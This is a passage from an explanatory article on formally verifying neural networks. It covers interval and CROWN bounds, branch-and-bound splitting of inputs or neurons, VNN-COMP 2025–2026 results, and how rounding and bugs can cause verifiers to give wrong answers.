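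When Xiang, Tran and Johnson allowed changes of up to 0.5 in a larger, 4-by-4 patch in the same corner, they had an example in which the network read the 2 as a 1. Changes to the 3-by-3 patch alone don't alter the network's answer for that image, so the example must change at least one of the seven additional pixels.

The preprint doesn't explain how the authors found this example. The algorithm could not have produced it, because it never runs the network on an individual image. Their public MATLAB tool offers a separate backward calculation that uses the specification to look for violations, though xiangweiming, in *IGNNV*, describes the tool as still in development.

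## Later experiments and today's verifiers

The 2018 algorithm needs a safety specification because the unsafe region determines which boxes it cuts. In 2020 Xiang and colleagues, now including Xiaodong Yang, published a version that estimates a network's range of outputs without a specification.

The 2020 version first runs the network on sample inputs and draws the smallest box around the sampled outputs. It then bisects the input set as before, but cuts an input box only if the interval bound on its outputs extends outside the sampled box. Cutting stops when the input boxes reach the tolerance. The algorithm returns a range for each output that covers all the bounds. Cutting an input box whose bound lies inside the sampled box wouldn't tighten this range, because the network has already produced outputs at the sampled extremes.

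On the robotic arm, with 1,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.01, the new version found the same range as a uniform grid but needed only a small fraction of the computation.

| Method | Boxes | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid | 16,384 | 4.4254 |
| Sample-guided cutting | 397 | 0.1423 |

Halving the range of each angle seven times gives the grid its 128 cells per side. Since both methods apparently used the same bounds, this test comes closer than those of 2018 to measuring the benefit of guided cutting alone. With a specification to check, the 2018 algorithm had proved the same arm safe using only 15 boxes, because it is much easier to show that the outputs stay within generous limits than to find out exactly how far they reach.

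Xiang and colleagues then applied the method to a car's adaptive cruise control. A tanh network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons sets the car's acceleration every 0.2 seconds, based on its speed, the distance and relative speed of the car in front, and two driver settings. The test starts with a gap of 83 to 86 (presumably in metres), and the car in front brakes hard. For each interval, the method estimates the range of accelerations the network might output, and the CORA toolbox calculates the positions and speeds the cars could then have. The next interval starts from those results, so any overestimate can carry over. The estimates were still tight enough to prove that the car keeps a safe distance, defined as 10 plus 1.4 times the car's speed, for the five seconds the test covers.

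### Straight-line bounds

Everett and colleagues built on the 2020 version and reduced the error on the robotic arm by 96%. They always cut the box whose bound sticks out farthest, a rule they call greedy, and they compute tighter bounds with CROWN, a method published in 2018. Neither they nor Xiang and colleagues in 2020 cite the specification-guided preprint.

Unlike interval bounds, CROWN takes some account of how neurons vary together. It places one straight line above each activation function and another below it. Suppose a ReLU neuron's weighted sum z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. Then

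αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Because both limits are linear in z, CROWN can substitute them backwards through the layers until the limits on the output depend only on the network's inputs. Terms that cancel in the real network can then cancel in the bound too.

The one-input network from the worked example, y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 7) with x from 0 to 8, shows the difference. The 2018 algorithm had to examine 13 boxes to prove that y stays below 7.3. With straight lines, the first term is exactly x, since x is never negative, and the second is at least α(x − 7). So

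y ≤ x − α(x − 7).

If α is 0, this gives y ≤ x, which still allows y to be 8. If α is 1, x cancels out and y is at most 7, which proves the network safe without any cuts. Because the choice of line affects the bound, current verifiers search for good values of α.

Everett and colleagues also used random networks with two inputs to measure the effect of the bounds. They allowed up to 100 bound calculations per network and averaged the error over ten networks. The error is the surplus area of the estimated outline divided by the area of the true one.

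| Method | One hidden layer of 100 neurons | Several hidden layers of 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound, no cutting | 9.06 | 107,000 |
| Interval bound, greedy cutting | 1.44 | 19,300 |
| CROWN, no cutting | 1.55 | 574 |
| CROWN, greedy cutting | 0.0665 | 0.165 |

For the deep networks, one CROWN calculation gave an error 34 times smaller than 100 interval calculations with careful cutting did. With cutting, CROWN's error was over 100,000 times smaller than the interval bound's.

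The new cutting order mattered much less here than on the arm. With interval bounds on the deep networks, it reduced the error by only 8% compared with the 2020 order. The 2020 order did better with CROWN on the shallow networks when the goal was a range for each output instead of a close-fitting outline.

The table shows the number of calculations, but a CROWN calculation takes longer than an interval one. In a timed test on a ReLU version of the arm network, greedy cutting with CROWN still matched the accuracy of the 2020 method with only about a fifth of the computation.

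Tighter bounds can also let a robot move less cautiously. In a simulation by Everett and colleagues, a robot had to avoid another robot whose position it knew only to within half a metre. It chose its moves by their worst-case value, calculated from bounds on a neural network's outputs. It reached its goal in nine seconds with looser bounds and in seven with CROWN and greedy cutting, still without a collision.

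### Splitting inputs or neurons

Computer scientists would classify the 2018 algorithm as branch and bound. Such a method calculates a bound for a problem, discards the problem if the bound settles it, and otherwise splits it into smaller problems and repeats. The 2018 algorithm uses the interval bound and splits the input set. Other verifiers for ReLU networks split neurons instead.

A ReLU neuron is on when its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. Neuron splitting treats the two cases as separate problems. The neuron is linear in each, so its bound has no slack.

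In the one-input example, the verifier needs to split only the neuron max(0, x − 7). When the neuron is on, the output is x − (x − 7) = 7. When it is off, the output is x, which is at most 7. These two cases complete the proof, but the second works only if the verifier applies the condition x ≤ 7, since the original input range would allow an output of 8. β-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, includes such conditions when it calculates the bounds.

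A verifier that splits the input box has to choose which side to cut. Always cutting the longest side can waste a lot of work on inputs that hardly matter. If only two of ten equally wide inputs affect the output, halving all ten sides produces 1,024 boxes, while halving just those two produces four.

Several research groups therefore estimated the effect of a cut before making it. ReluVal (2018) used gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each input. In 2019 Rubies-Royo and colleagues used shadow prices, which in linear optimisation measure how much a result would improve if one limit moved slightly. Bunel and colleagues, also in 2019, chose which side to cut by estimating the effect on the bound. Everett and colleagues note that shadow prices help to choose a side but not the next box to cut, so rules for choosing sides and rules for choosing boxes complement each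 other.

### What current verifiers do

VNN-COMP, an annual competition held since 2020, runs verifiers on a common set of problems. It grew out of the 2019 Stanford symposium whose programme included the specification-guided paper. Taylor Johnson, who co-wrote that paper, is one of the competition's two general chairs.

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observe that the best tools seem to be converging on one design. They calculate linear bounds, as CROWN does, on graphics processors and use them within branch and bound. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools. These are five that represent the different ways of splitting:

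| Tool | Place in 2025 (of 7) | Place in 2026 (of 13) | What it splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | inputs or neurons |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | neurons |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | inputs on small problems, neurons on larger ReLU networks |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | inputs and neurons together |
| Agate | did not enter | 13 | inputs |

Agate is closest to the 2018 algorithm because it combines interval bounds with input splitting. Unlike the 2018 algorithm, it searches for counterexamples at the same time. Agate finished last, but this is weak evidence against the combination because Agate was an early version and a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

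SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that does no splitting, finished ninth, ahead of four tools including Agate. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and CROWN with optimised lines, and stops if neither produces a proof. Its ranking suggests that good bounds alone are enough for many of the problems.

CORA also resembles the 2018 algorithm in using the specification to narrow down where unsafe inputs could be. The Vanderbilt group's tool, NNV, came fifth in both years with a different approach. It first tries random inputs, and if none is unsafe, it calculates the output set with increasingly precise methods until one proves the network safe or time runs out.

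PyRAT's division of labour fits the arithmetic of cutting. Four of the competition's benchmarks show how the number of boxes depends on the number of inputs:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Boxes after halving every side once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 4 |
| ACAS Xu aircraft networks | 5 | 13,000 | 32 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | a number with 925 digits |
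| TinyImageNet images | 9,408 | 3.6 million | a number with 2,833 digits |

Splitting a pixel's range also achieves little, because one pixel rarely has much influence on the result, whereas a neuron can combine information from many pixels. Still, PyRAT's practice reflects its developers' judgement. A controlled test would run one verifier with both kinds of splitting and the same bounds, on networks with different numbers of inputs.

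ACAS Xu is the best-known benchmark with few inputs. Its 45 networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. The competition checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. When researchers first verified these properties, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per problem, and all 13 tools entered this benchmark in 2026.

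The winner, α,β-CROWN, had also won every edition from 2021 to 2025, according to *Clip-and-Verify* by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues. Their technique, which became part of α,β-CROWN in 2025, uses linear bounds to shrink a box before splitting it. In the one-input example, the bound y ≤ x means the output can reach 7.3 only if x is at least 7.3. A verifier can therefore discard all inputs below 7.3 at once and continue with the range from 7.3 to 8. Interval bounds can't do this because they limit the output without relating it to the input.

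The α,β-CROWN team reports that clipping can more than halve the running time for problems about Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a controlled system, such as a drone, settles into a stable state. The competition's Lyapunov benchmark has only six inputs, so input splitting is practical.

### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers can themselves be wrong. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one. In 2025, under the stricter way of checking counterexamples, NeuralSAT gave five answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, CORA gave two, and SobolBox gave 55. SobolBox estimates output ranges from samples, so its "Safe" answers are not proofs. One benchmark tests for wrong "Safe" answers by hiding counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. In 2025 every problem in it had a hidden counterexample, so any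 "Safe" answer indicated a bug.

Checking software by hand becomes harder as AI writes more of it. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The 2020 algorithm, as printed, can wrongly drop a box. It takes a box off the list and tests it, and if the box fails but is already too small to cut, the algorithm stops. It then returns the bounds it has accepted and those still on the list. The removed box is in neither group, so the estimate can miss that box's outputs. Putting the box back before stopping would fix this. The mistake may exist only in the printed version, since all 5,000 random outputs in the arm test lay inside the estimate.

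In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) show how to rule out some of these errors. They studied VERAPAK, a verifier that cuts boxes and passes them to interchangeable tools. Some of these tools search for counterexamples, and others try to prove safety. The team rewrote VERAPAK's cutting procedure in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking. The procedure cuts one or more sides of a box, usually the longest first, into equal slices. For example, cutting both sides of a 10-by-8 box into four gives 16 boxes measuring 2.5 by 2.

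Davis and colleagues proved that the smaller boxes lie inside the original, overlap only at their edges and have the same total volume, and that no part of the original is missing. The proof took about 300 lines on top of about 100 lines of program, and Dafny checks it in just over two minutes. The proof covers only the cutting step, so the tools that calculate the bounds need separate proofs. A mistake in handling the list, like the one in the 2020 algorithm, could also still lose a box.

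They also proved that the halving eventually ends. With real numbers a program could halve a box forever, so the proof sets a limit based on the smallest positive number that a computer can store in single precision, 2⁻¹⁴⁹. A side of length 1 reaches that length after 149 halvings, so a box with five such sides allows 745. This guarantees an end only in principle, because 745 rounds of halving could produce 2⁷⁴⁵ boxes. The tolerance in the 2018 algorithm is a far more practical limit.

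The proof concerns real numbers, but VERAPAK runs in Python with floating-point numbers, and rounding can break the guarantee that nothing is missing. For example, a program might use VERAPAK's published formula to halve a side that runs from 1 to the next single-precision number, 1 + 2⁻²³. The formula finds the end of each slice by adding the slice's width to its start. The true midpoint can't be stored in single precision and rounds down to 1, so both slices run from 1 to 1 and neither includes the upper end of the original side. A program that bisects boxes can avoid such gaps by calculating the midpoint once and using it as the end of one half and the start of the other, so that the halves meet however the midpoint is rounded.

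To check the Python program, Davis and colleagues ran it on 100,000 generated cases for each function they tested and found no violations. Their checks allowed relative errors of up to one part in 10,000, so they would not have detected a gap as small as the one above. The tests make serious mistakes in the cutting code unlikely, but the proof still doesn't cover that code.

Rounding also affects the bounds. If a calculated upper limit is slightly below the true one, a verifier may discard a box that contains an unsafe output. It can prevent this by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, though this makes it somewhat slower and the bounds somewhat looser. PyRAT's developers say that its results are sound despite rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they don't claim this for graphics processors.

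In 2025 the organisers of VNN-COMP found counterexamples that produced an unsafe output on one machine and a safe output on another. When they scored the results with a tolerance of one millionth, NNV and another tool, nnenum, swapped places in the ranking.

For 2026 the organisers tightened the rules. The input of a counterexample must now lie exactly within the input set, and a fixed version of the software that runs the network determines the output. If that output misses the unsafe region by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets full points, but the organisers don't count the counterexample as evidence against a tool that answered "Safe". Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that when an output lies extremely close to the boundary, whether it counts as unsafe can still depend on the software and hardware that run the network.
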